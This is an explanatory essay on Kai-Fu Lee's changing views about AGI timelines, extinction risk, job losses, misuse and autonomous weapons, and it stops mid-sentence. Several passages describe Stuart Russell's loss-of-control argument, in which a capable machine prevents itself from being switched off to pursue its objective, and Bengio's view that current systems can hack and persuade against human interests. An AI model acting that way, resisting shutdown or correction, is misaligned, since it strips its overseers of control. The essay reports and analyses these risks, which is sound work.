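# Kai-Fu Lee on AI extinction risk and near-term harms

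## What did Kai-Fu Lee argue about superintelligence and extinction before 2023?

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复, born 1961) is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and author. For the doctorate he finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, he built Sphinx, a program that recognised continuous speech from a large vocabulary without prior training on the speaker's voice. He then worked at Apple, founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. In 2009 he started Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm that managed nearly $2 billion by 2018, according to the website Edge. He reached readers outside China with two books, *AI Superpowers* (2018) and *AI 2041* (2021), and founded the AI company 01.AI in 2023.

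When Lee began writing in English about AI and human survival in 2017, several famous people had already warned of the danger. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* collects the best-known warnings. In 2014, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that year that full AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates also said he was concerned. Lee thought machines that dangerous were far off and perhaps impossible, and that people should worry about mass unemployment and inequality instead.

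Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every such task. The historian Bess (2020) explains in *Plan B for Strong AI* why many experts expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. A human-level machine could work on improving AI, the improved machine would be better at that work, and the cycle would speed up. If the cycle ran very fast, it would produce a "hard takeoff". The singularity is the imagined point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable.

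Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The route usually discussed is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. People give a machine an objective but never manage to specify it completely. A sufficiently capable machine works out that it will fail at the objective if someone switches it off, so it takes steps to prevent that, even if it has no hatred of humans or instinct to survive.

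### What he said, from 2017 to 2021

In a June 2017 *New York Times* essay, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee wrote that the singularity and machine control of humans were interesting to consider but "not pressing", because they might not arise for "hundreds of years, if ever". He saw no known path to "general" AI from the best tools of the day, such as the Google program that had just beaten the world's best Go player. By general AI he meant self-aware programs that have common sense, know multiple domains, and feel and understand emotions.

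That is much more demanding than the definition of AGI above. A program that outthought people in science, business and war would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything, and Russell's mechanism doesn't require feelings. So part of the gap Lee saw between the tools of 2017 and general AI came from his definition.

*人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), an article in a Chinese science journal on whether AI will threaten humanity, presented the essay to Chinese readers as a warning about the world economy. It highlighted Lee's concern with global economic imbalance and shifts of power between countries, and placed that concern in a long-running dispute over whether to develop AI at all.

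Lee's bluntest words on extinction appeared in Chinese that summer. In late July Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's doomsday predictions irresponsible, and Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* reported Musk's reply a day later. Days afterwards Sinovation published a Chinese version of a column Lee had written for Quartz, *机器人能帮着赚钱、省钱、提高生产力,也助人们回归人性* ("Robots can help make money, save money and raise productivity, and help people return to their humanity"). Sinovation's introduction quoted an earlier remark in which Lee, drawing on 37 years of AI research, development and investment, said that sensational talk of "superintelligence" and "exterminating humanity" had no real engineering basis at all. He also said that too much worry could distract people from AI's opportunities and its more urgent problems. In the column itself he was a little more careful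 about dates, writing that all-knowing AI would not appear for decades and perhaps never would.

In *We Are Here To Create*, a March 2018 talk that Edge published, Lee (2018) dismissed dystopian predictions as "just nonsense" and said that people who saw a singularity ahead had "absolutely no engineering reality" behind them. He supposed that anything was possible "a hundred or a thousand years from now", including a machine that reasons like a human.

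*AI Superpowers* followed in September. In a passage quoted in AI and Faith's review of the book, Lee wrote that there were no known algorithms for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. He put it "many decades, if not centuries" away and saw a real possibility that nobody would ever achieve it. He reserved the phrase "real underlying threat" for social disorder and political collapse caused by unemployment and inequality, as SF Magazine's reviewer noted. In a podcast from the same year, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*, he conceded that AGI, if someone invented it, would create far more wealth than the narrow AI he was promoting, but he did not "place high odds on that".

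In *The Art of AI*, a 2020 Project Syndicate interview, he repeated the book's sentence about algorithms and engineering routes almost word for word. However, he no longer spoke of centuries, and said AGI was "many decades away". He said he could not guarantee that scientists would not make the breakthroughs needed for AGI and superintelligence, but he still thought the idea was overhyped and caused unnecessary fear.

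*AI 2041*, which Lee wrote with the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, pairs ten stories set about twenty years ahead with Lee's essays on the technology. Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes* reproduces his answer on whether deep learning would become AGI: "I don't believe it will happen by 2041." Warwick's review of the book treats this passage as the clear statement of Lee's position. Lee also called the obsession with AGI narcissistic because it treats the human mind as the gold standard. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt published in *Time*, Lee (2021) listed an "AI-driven apocalypse" among the projections that are "usually speculative or exaggerated".

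Within nine months, Lee's estimate went from hundreds of years to decades and then to a hundred or a thousand years, and he gave no calculation for any of these figures. His 2021 statement is the most modest, because it covers only the twenty years that the book is about, not 2042 or later. He never ruled AGI out. His case against worrying about extinction rested almost entirely on how long he thought superintelligence would take, and he offered no reason to think it would be safe if someone built it. In the Project Syndicate interview, he said without elaborating that such a machine "may or may not" end humankind.

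### The missing breakthroughs

Lee's argument starts from what AI was in 2017. He gave the example of a program that uses a huge number of repayment histories to decide whether to lend to an applicant, with the goal, set by someone else, of making the lender a profit. He called this "a spreadsheet on steroids". On the podcast Voices in AI, he said the method works when the task lies in one domain, there is plenty of data that people can label with the right answers, and new cases resemble the old ones. He placed creativity, strategy, common sense and thinking across domains outside what it could do. The interviewer raised Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which AlphaGo's makers thought a human would have chosen one time in ten thousand. Kai-Fu Lee would not call it creative because, he said, humans had set the program's goal and it had searched cleverly inside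 an artificial domain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he described the AI of the time as "just a really smart pattern recognizer".

Lee also drew a conclusion about danger from this. He said in the Edge talk that narrow AI has no self-awareness and therefore no desire "to love or dominate a human being". The conclusion was right for the systems of 2018, since a loan program cannot model the person who might unplug it. The reasoning does not carry over to more capable machines. Russell argues that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is switched off.

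Next comes the distance from such tools to AGI. Lee told Project Syndicate that crossing it would take a string of scientific advances, each on the scale of deep learning or greater. (Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, the method behind the AI boom of the 2010s.) The advances would have to supply six abilities that narrow AI lacked:

- multi-domain learning, so that one system can master several fields;
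- domain-independent learning, so that what it learns does not depend on the field it learned it in;
- natural-language understanding;
- commonsense reasoning;
- planning;
- learning from a small number of examples, as people do, where a neural network might want millions.

Lee added that emotionally intelligent robots might also need self-awareness, humour, love, empathy and an appreciation of beauty. This improved on the *Times* essay by separating intellectual abilities from emotional ones. But *AI 2041* mixed them again, listing creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness as examples of unsolved problems. Researchers can test whether a program can plan or can learn from five examples, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, so a forecast that depends on it is hard to check.

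Lee also argued that breakthroughs are rare. He counted only one innovation like deep learning since 1957, "one time out of sixty years". He thought believers in the singularity had seen AlphaGo improve quickly and wrongly extrapolated that pace to every other field. In his view, only the number of applications of a mature technology was growing exponentially, and that growth would end once people had built them all. He called exponential invention "a ridiculous concept". This is a fair objection about the path to AGI, but it does not address the cycle that Bess describes, which begins after AGI, when machines can do the inventing.

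In *AI 2041*, Lee wrote that AGI would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning". He considered a dozen in twenty years unlikely because the field had produced one such breakthrough in over sixty years.

If breakthroughs arrive at random at Lee's steady rate of one per sixty years, twenty years would bring a third of a breakthrough on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28 percent, and the chance of twelve would be practically zero. Lee's rate is uncertain because it rests on one event. The standard 95 percent interval around a count of one extends to about 5.6, so the true rate could be more than five times his. Even then, the chance of twelve in twenty years would be below one in a million.

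So if the rate is steady, the conclusion depends on needing twelve breakthroughs. If one were enough, the same calculation would give 28 percent at Lee's rate and 84 percent at the top of the interval, neither of which is remote. Lee did not say how he reached a dozen. The figure makes most sense if each missing ability needs its own discovery, but he gave no argument for that, and a single method might deliver several abilities at once. It is also not obvious that the rate should hold steady while money, researchers and computing power pour into the field.

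Lee's own history of AI gives a further reason for doubt. In the Edge talk he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the three researchers he credited with deep learning, was working on neural networks across the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. Lee said that work did not take off then because, although most of the technology already existed, the field lacked training data and computing power. He also credited the better algorithms that came later, but by his account much of the one great breakthrough consisted of old ideas with enough data and fast enough chips. Three years later, however, in a summary of *AI 2041* that he read aloud for the Next Big Idea Club, he criticised theories of superintelligence for resting on the assumption that exponentially faster computers would bring exponentially smarter AI. He said they left out the new breakthroughs that creativity,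 common sense and love would also require. He may be right, but people in 1990 could have said much the same about recognising faces.

Like Lee, Yoshua Bengio, one of the three deep-learning pioneers, distrusted dated predictions. In *Superintelligence*, written in or after January 2022, he said that the best AI researchers could not seriously make them. He was referring to headlines that promised machines smarter than humans by 2029, and he pointed out that researchers had no consensus on the future pace of progress. That lack of consensus counts against "many decades" as much as against 2029. Lee had said in the Edge talk that "you cannot predict further advancements", a few paragraphs before he mentioned a hundred or a thousand years. If breakthroughs are unpredictable, a forecast should cover a wide range of dates and give some probability to the early ones. Lee withdrew part of his case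 after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### From "far off" to "not urgent"

Even if Lee was right about the dates, it does not follow that the problem could wait. Russell argues against this inference in his 2019 article. On timing, he responds to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Elsewhere he answers Oren Etzioni, Yann LeCun, Rodney Brooks, Steven Pinker and others. He does not name Lee, but his reply to Ng applies directly to Lee's argument, which is of the same kind.

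Russell wrote that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on when it will arrive and how long a solution will take to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. If a danger will arrive in 2100 and the solution takes thirty years, work can wait until 2070, but if the solution takes ninety years, work should have begun in 2010. In these statements, Lee talked a great deal about when the danger might arrive but did not estimate how long a solution would take.

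Uncertainty about when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take strengthens the case for starting early, because work should begin once there is a real chance that the danger will come first. Lee conceded such a chance each time he declined to rule out AGI.

The asteroid comparison is generous, however, because astronomers can compute an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what they would have to deflect. Lee could have answered that, without any known route to AGI, nobody knew what it would look like, so safety work done in 2017 might well be wasted on the wrong design. This is probably the best defence of his position, and it follows from his claim about missing algorithms, but he did not make it in these statements.

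Russell's work offered a possible answer. He wanted to replace the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective specified by humans. That model was already widespread, and he pointed to social media algorithms that learn to get more clicks by manipulating what people prefer. Researchers could start working on this flaw without knowing how anyone would reach AGI. Lee identified the same flaw in *AI 2041*, where he traced the harms of social media to the danger of "single-mindedly optimizing a single objective function". But he treated it as a problem of advertising and corporate profit, and did not ask what it would mean in a far more capable machine.

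Lee expected technical fixes to arrive as problems appeared. In his summary of the book, he said that when people discovered electricity could kill, the best response was to invent the circuit breaker. That approach works when a society can survive the first accidents and learn from them, so it is a poor model for extinction or any irreversible loss of control.

Russell's point shows that some people should have been working on control well before AGI was in sight, but not how many, or that their work mattered more than work on unemployment. Lee made a comparative claim in the Edge talk, that we should "probably focus our energy on what is here today". Someone could accept Russell's asteroid argument and still give most of the money to retraining workers.

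Lee reasoned about jobs much as Russell did. He told IEEE Spectrum that earlier technological revolutions took a century or longer, which gave people time to develop and to invent new kinds of work, whereas AI would allow basically one generation. He admitted that the date was debatable and might be 15, 20 or 30 years off, but he did not treat that as a reason to wait.

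## Which dangers did he put first, and how have those warnings fared?

Lee told WBUR (2018) that job loss was the biggest concern for the next 15 to 20 years, because many jobs are repetitive and people can train AI to do them. He also warned about people who would use AI to harm others, and about autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without a human decision.

### Why he expected routine office work to go

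Lee bases his forecast on his view of AI as a program that learns one task from a huge amount of data. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that such software would gradually replace bank tellers, customer service representatives, telemarketers, stock and bond traders, and even paralegals and radiologists. Factory workers, construction workers and drivers would follow as the technology came to control robots and vehicles. He told IEEE Spectrum that once a system is running, its owner pays only for things like servers, electricity and bandwidth, so competitors have to automate too.

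Lee knew this business as an investor. His firm had backed a lender that could issue 30 million loans a year with almost no human involvement. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021) reports that by October 2021, 80 percent of the AI companies in which the firm had invested were promoting their products mainly as a way to replace people. That figure is good evidence of what start-ups were trying to sell but weaker evidence that they would succeed, and Lee stood to profit if they did.

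In a January 2019 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said that economists' estimates of the share of jobs displaced over the next ten or twelve years ran from 9 to about 46 percent. He favoured the higher estimates because China and the United States were both driving the technology forward, and because most think tanks had counted only direct swaps, such as one robot for one cashier, and missed companies that change a whole industry. For example, if enough borrowers use a lending app that decides in two seconds, banks no longer need loan officers, even though the app does not directly replace any one of them.

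Lee's estimates of job losses varied. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he estimated that roughly half of all jobs would disappear within a decade. The figure people remembered came from the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, days after the Council talk. According to WDEF's *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*, Lee predicted that machines could do 40 percent of the world's jobs in as little as 15 years. Headline writers at WDEF and at CBS News, in *Venture capitalist*, changed "could" to "will displace".

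A job that a machine could do is lost only if the employer finds the machine cheaper and trusts it with the work, and a worker who loses one job may find another. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, cites a McKinsey projection for the United States in which about 36 million jobs would be displaced and 41 million created by 2035, while about 11 million workers may need to move to a different line of work. The same projection could therefore be reported as a loss of 36 million jobs or a net gain of 5 million. Only about one in seven displaced workers would move smoothly into a new job, according to the projection.

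On 2 December 2026, Lee told a *Fortune* conference in Macau that 40 percent was now "a very conservative estimate". He said language models and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had advanced faster than he predicted. Ganglani reports no new figure from him, only "a larger number".

The jobs Lee considers most at risk have also changed. In 2017 he thought AI was poorly suited to creativity and planning, and in 2019 he counted strategy among the things it could not do. He now includes analysis, brainstorming and strategy in the work most at risk. Even if 40 percent proves too low, his original reasoning will have been only partly right, because it was about routine work in a single domain. He based the higher estimate on what AI can do and cited no count of people out of work.

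### What the employment figures show

In February 2024, Lee told the Economic Club of New York that job losses would become measurable that year. He said immigration, Covid and remote work had made the 2023 figures hard to interpret, but 2024 would have a reasonable year to compare against, and the difference would be "very pronounced".

The best evidence in his favour concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Occupations are exposed to AI if it can do or assist with many of their tasks. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The paper's August 2026 revision, which covers data to June 2026, puts the gap for young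 workers at 19 percent.

A 19 percent gap means that employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, not that it fell by 19 percent. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, for example, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had shrunk by about 11 percent.

The details fit Lee's mechanism fairly well. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for human tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where it mostly complements workers. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. But it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some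 of the trends began before generative AI. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect.

The timing of the fall in job postings makes it hard to blame AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. Another 2026 paper raises the same objection in its title, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

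In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for AI's effect on employment in a group where many people expected to see it next. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey, to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Because official unemployment leaves out people who have stopped searching, Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

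This doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The harm to that graduate may be serious, but it is far from the mass unemployment Lee described.

Payroll totals by industry show no clear effect either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares industries with different exposure to language models through the first quarter of 2026. It estimates that losses at continuing establishments were 1.1 percentage points larger in more exposed industries, but the standard error is 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be zero. According to the paper, slow adoption and no effect would look the same in payroll data at this stage. If AI is spreading slowly, the change should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, which is where the Stanford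 researchers found it.

So Lee's 2024 forecast was too early and too strong. The Stanford researchers first documented their gap in August 2025, and economists still disagree about its cause. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said he expected more displacement by now. It is too early to judge the 40 percent forecast, because fifteen years from January 2019 is 2034, and Lee said "as soon as". The employment data don't yet support raising it, and AI's capabilities are a poor guide to employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2025 benchmark on which AI matched or beat up to 47 percent of industry professionals, but the same paper found that experienced workers' employment was stable.

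In August 2017, after reproducing parts of Lee's essay, the blogger Deric Bownds pointed readers to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, for the view that AI was a long way from causing the crisis Lee described. Marcus had written in a *New York Times* essay that July that AI still had "a long, long way to go". He pointed out that robots fell over while opening doors, driverless cars often needed human help, and no machine could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) quotes the essay at length, and the quoted passages do not mention Lee.

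Lee could reply that a program doesn't need to read the way a child does to approve a loan. But many office jobs involve reading, so Marcus's point was a fair objection to the tools of 2017, though it is weaker now. Marcus thought progress would require a new paradigm that combined learning from data with built-in models of how the world works. Language models learned to read mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, which Lee hadn't expected to work either.

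### Care work, conditional income and poor countries

Lee expected displaced workers to need new work as well as money. He thought retraining them for creative or strategic jobs would be hard. AI lacked the people skills of a bartender, but he asked how many bartenders a society really needs. He proposed "service jobs of love", meaning work that AI cannot do, that society needs and that gives people a sense of purpose. His examples included taking an older person to the doctor, mentoring at an orphanage and sponsoring someone at Alcoholics Anonymous. Volunteers already do much of this, and Lee wanted to turn it into paid work.

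He proposed to pay for it through a conditional basic income. Unlike a universal basic income, which goes to everyone unconditionally, Lee's version would go to people in financial need who either trained for employable skills or committed to a certain number of hours of voluntary service. In *AI Superpowers* he changed this into a "social investment stipend", which Strategic Finance describes as a decent government salary for care work, community service and education. He objected to unconditional payments because he thought many people would use them to train for another job that AI would soon take.

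The plan addresses the bartender problem because the state would create demand that the market does not. It relies on people preferring human company, and Lee had some evidence for that. In 2021, he told an audience about a robot in a home for the elderly whose most popular feature was customer service, because residents wanted someone to talk to. In February 2024, however, he told the Economic Club that AI characters could be empathetic and would make "wonderful friends" because they never lose patience. If he was right, some of the work he had planned for displaced workers could also be automated.

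The money would come from high taxes on companies that profit from AI, so he expected poor countries to suffer most. More data makes a better product, which attracts more talent and more users, who produce more data. Lee thought this cycle would concentrate the profits in the United States and China. Other countries would lose routine jobs without having AI companies to tax, and their growing populations would become a burden instead of an asset. In 2017 he predicted that they would accept welfare payments from whichever of the two powers supplied their AI, in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their citizens. He called the situation "a disaster in the making" in 2024, naming Africa and the poorer countries of Southeast Asia and Latin America, and in Macau he repeated the point about taxes.

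Low wages should protect some of these workers for a time. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations about a $300,000 robot dishwasher that paid for itself in a year and a half if it replaced five people, a saving of about $40,000 a year per worker. Where each worker costs $4,000 a year, the machine would take fifteen years to pay for itself. Software does not require such expensive machinery, so call centres and outsourced office work look more exposed than kitchens or farms. The studies of young workers and graduates use American data, so they cannot show whether Lee is right about poor countries.

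### Misuse

In 2019 Lee's second-biggest concern was security. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a hacker could turn self-driving cars into weapons, and that tampering with AI might be harder to detect than a computer virus. A virus leaves a program that someone can find, but a deep-learning model is a giant array of numbers that keeps changing as it learns. An attacker might alter some of those numbers so that a face-recognition system overlooks a particular terrorist.

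After ChatGPT came out, he worried more about AI helping criminals. He told TIME in 2023 that AI able to discover things people did not know might produce new ways of harming others, new weapons, and misinformation that manipulates people for profit or "evil intent". At the Economic Club the following February, he gave more specific examples, including the next biological weapon, ways to get past airport security, election manipulation and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people.

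A deepfake can ruin someone's life or mislead voters, while a biological weapon could kill people in enormous numbers. Lee gave no dates or probabilities for either, so his warnings about misuse cannot be proved wrong the way his forecast for 2024 was. He also did not estimate how much AI would help someone who already had the skill to make a weapon, and the added risk depends heavily on that.

Lee had little faith in voluntary self-regulation, because he expected greed to drive companies to do harmful things and rationalise them. He wanted governments to start with existing laws, such as those against fraud and false advertising, and to hold AI companies to measurable commitments with consequences for breaking them. Fraud law is a sensible tool against deepfake scams, but it does little about a biological weapon, because punishment would come after the deaths. Preventing such an attack would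 depend almost entirely on the commitments, and Lee did not say what they should contain.

### Autonomous weapons

Lee called autonomous weapons the worst case of all AI in his 2019 talk. He made the full argument in *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay adapted from *AI 2041* and published in *The Atlantic* on 11 September 2021. In it, he ranked autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms. He cited Israel's Harpy drone as an example already in use. It flies to an area, hunts for specific targets and destroys them with explosives.

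His more alarming example was a bird-sized drone that recognises a particular person and fires a small charge into their skull. Lee wrote that an experienced hobbyist could build one for less than $1,000, and that such a drone had nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018. That overstates the precedent. The attack showed that cheap drones could threaten a head of state, but by most accounts people flew them by remote control.

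He also wrote that a swarm of 10,000 drones could wipe out half a city for as little as $10 million, which is $1,000 per drone. If each drone kills one person, the swarm kills at most 10,000 people, or half of a town of 20,000. Killing half of a city of a million would take 500,000 drones and $500 million, not counting misses, defences or the work of launching them. Many governments could still afford that, but a terrorist group would find it much harder.

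Lee acknowledged that autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives and help a responsible military avoid killing civilians, but he thought the dangers far outweighed these benefits. Attackers would no longer need to risk their own lives, they could use facial recognition to target a whole group of people for killing, and it would be unclear who was accountable for mistakes.

The most important part of the essay is about deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first can expect the victim to strike back. Lee argued that deterrence fails for autonomous weapons because a surprise attack may be untraceable and the attacker may be a terrorist group rather than a state. Attacks could also provoke fast responses that escalate, potentially to nuclear war.

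His argument is most convincing for assassination and terrorism. It is weaker for conquest, because a government that wants to take territory has to reveal itself eventually, so its victim can still threaten to retaliate. His warnings about untraceable attacks and rapid escalation are also in some tension, since a country that does not know who attacked it has no obvious target. Both could happen if frightened governments retaliate on suspicion, which is plausible in a crisis and would be extremely dangerous.

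Lee discussed three remedies and found serious problems with each:

- Requiring a human to make every lethal decision would give up much of the speed that makes the weapons valuable, and countries could easily evade the rule.
- A ban had encouraging precedents in those on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia opposed one.
- Regulation would need a workable definition of an autonomous weapon and a way to audit for violations.

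A month later, at the event Parsons describes, he thought it was probably too late for a complete ban or for a rule that only humans may trigger weapons. He suggested legislation and built-in hardware that detects harmful use, and feared that it might take a catastrophe before the world acted. In 2019 he had said his biggest personal concern was that terrorists would not obey a treaty, and even a successful treaty would not solve that problem.

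In December 2023, a little over two years after Lee's essay, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views on autonomous weapons. The resolution did not ban or restrict the weapons.

The urgency of the worst case is uncertain. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that AI was already starting to play an important role on battlefields, but he thought it might take several decades before war began to move faster than humans can manage. Lee's fear of runaway escalation depends partly on war speeding up in this way, unlike his fear of assassins with cheap drones.

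Lee wrote that the arms race, if nobody stops it, will become "a race toward oblivion", an outcome he called an "existential disaster". He therefore treated one of his nearer dangers as existential. Yet in the *Time* excerpt from the same book, he dismissed talk of an "AI-driven apocalypse" as usually speculative or exaggerated. The two passages are compatible only if "apocalypse" in the excerpt means machines turning on humanity by themselves. In the *Atlantic* essay, people build and launch the weapons, and part of the danger is that the machines lack the common sense to understand what an attack might set off. Such a catastrophe would not require AGI, so Lee's argument that AGI was many breakthroughs away is no reason to discount it.

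## How did his view change after ChatGPT?

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Lee gave up his forecast that AGI was decades away. In 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by others it was "within grasp". He did not name the measures. TIME's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, not the feelings and self-awareness that Lee required in 2017.

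Lee explained the change on 13 February 2024 at the Economic Club of New York, when the Bloomberg presenter Caroline Hyde asked how the pace of AI could have surprised someone with his experience. He said it had seemed "inconceivable" that AGI could emerge from teaching a program to predict the next word in all the world's text, and added, "I thought five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed." He said OpenAI had been right and had surprised 99 percent of the AI community. Three years earlier, in *AI 2041*, he had written that AGI would probably take a dozen more breakthroughs, about twice as many as he recalled in 2024.

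Lee briefly acknowledged extinction risk in the same talk. He proposed "forgetting all about" AGI, the "science fiction elements" and the existential threats, added that "all those are legitimate problems, but this is the Economic Club", and moved on to business. This was a change from 2017, when he had said that talk of exterminating humanity had no engineering basis. But he gave no probability, and when he listed his "bigger worries" later that morning, he named job losses, polarisation and criminals. He seems to have accepted extinction as a respectable subject without giving it higher priority among his own concerns.

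Lee told Hyde he was "cautiously optimistic" because humanity had overcome many crises without knowing in advance how. This is weak evidence about extinction, because anyone able to look back would see a record of survival whether humanity had been safe or merely lucky.

He addressed the question of control more directly in October 2025 at Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Kazakhstan. According to Kazinform's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025), he said the largest technology companies were racing too fast to test their systems properly and were neglecting "safe, controllable models", which could trigger a large-scale crisis. He was not talking about extinction there, and the February 2024 remark remains his latest known statement on existential threats.

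### The six missing abilities

In 2020, Lee told Project Syndicate that AI lacked six abilities it would need for AGI, but by late 2026 it had most of them.

Natural-language understanding is the clearest case. People now give AI systems long, untidy instructions in ordinary language, and the systems usually follow them.

AI has also achieved **multi-domain learning**. Lee said in 2024 that matching the best AI system would take a few hundred PhDs in a room, each answering questions in their own field. He estimated the system's IQ at roughly 300 by tripling a score of 90 on a test he did not name. An IQ ranks a person among other people, so the number means very little. He was still using the same figure in December 2026, after almost three years of rapid progress.

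By 2023, AI models were close to human level on some written tests of commonsense reasoning. In HellaSwag, for example, the task is to choose which of four endings plausibly continues an everyday scene. People get about 95.6 percent right, and OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4. Such tests show that a model knows how ordinary situations usually go, but they provide little evidence of whether it could handle a practical problem such as a leaking pipe.

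**Learning from a small number of examples** is now possible for trained models, but training them still takes a vast amount of data, as Lee said. In May 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions. ARC-AGI is a harder test. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version in December 2024, using a great deal of computing, and later models have done better. Yet all these models first train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

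AI's ability to plan has improved more recently. The journalist 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), reports that Bengio wrote in September 2026 that recent incidents showed AI planning over days or weeks. Lee agrees that planning is improving. In a May 2026 speech, reported in 环球网's *李开复给CEO划重点* (2026), he called agents "super employees" that plan and carry out work on their own, and said AI was overtaking human engineers on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in software projects. Repairing such a fault requires finding the cause, choosing a fix and checking that it works, so these scores are evidence of planning, at least over short periods.

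**Domain-independent learning** is the least complete. The same training method works in almost any field that people have written about, but much less well where data are scarce. In August 2026, Lee advised people in Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* to move into fields with little data and unpredictable surroundings, such as plumbing or air conditioner repair. He added that robots were far less capable than AI models.

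AI gained these abilities without a separate discovery for each one. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, the same month as Lee's *New York Times* essay. Engineers have since added important techniques, including ways to train a model to reason at length before it answers, but much of the progress came from training the same kind of network on more data with more chips. By Lee's own account, deep learning had succeeded in a similar way. The premise that AGI was decades away because it required many separate breakthroughs no longer holds.

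Lee now draws the line between people and AI in a different place. He told Beijing Daily that AI beats people at "left brain" work but has no "right brain", by which he means intuition and creativity. He said AI could never have produced the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. Almost no human could have produced them either, so they are a poor test of what separates people from machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had also provided a counterexample the year before. In May 2025, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969.

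A machine might not need a "right brain" to be dangerous. According to 董, Bengio thinks today's systems are already skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to act against human interests and cause serious harm.

Lee had called superintelligence "not pressing" because he expected it to be a long way off. That forecast failed, so he needs another reason. The failure doesn't show that extinction is likely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The failed forecast also doesn't weaken Lee's warnings about unemployment, misuse and autonomous weapons, which he based on the narrow AI of the 2010s. More capable systems make most of those problems more serious.

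### A pause that he thinks nobody could enforce

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Lee told the Economic Club that he would support a pause if someone could implement it and reliably detect violations, but that it was "just too impractical". Nuclear inspectors can look for fissile material, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. He called the idea of code that shuts chips off "science fiction" and expected determined researchers to find chips somewhere.

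The obvious reply is that the chips are the thing to look for. Proposals since then would track them in different ways:

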